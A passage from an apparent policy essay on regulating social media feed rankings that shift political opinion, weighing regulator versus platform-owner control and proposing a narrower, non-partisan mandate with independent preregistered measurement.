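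Measuring a feed's effect on opinion also creates a political problem that more money won't solve. Suppose a regulator had run the X experiment in 2023 and found a conservative shift of 0.12 SD. If it ordered X to remove the shift, a public authority would be deciding which opinions a feed may produce, but if it left the ranking alone, X's owner would decide. There is no neutral feed to require instead, since even a chronological one favours whoever posts most often. The Commission's investigation of Meta shows that demoting political content can also attract a regulator's attention.

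A narrower mandate would reduce the danger. A regulator could penalize companies only for outcomes that favor no political party, such as keeping people online much longer than they say they want or ignoring their choice of feed. Independent researchers could measure political effects under a preregistered plan and report shifts to the left and right in the same way, with no penalty for either. Voters and users could then draw their own conclusions, though a minister who disliked the results could still pressure the company informally.
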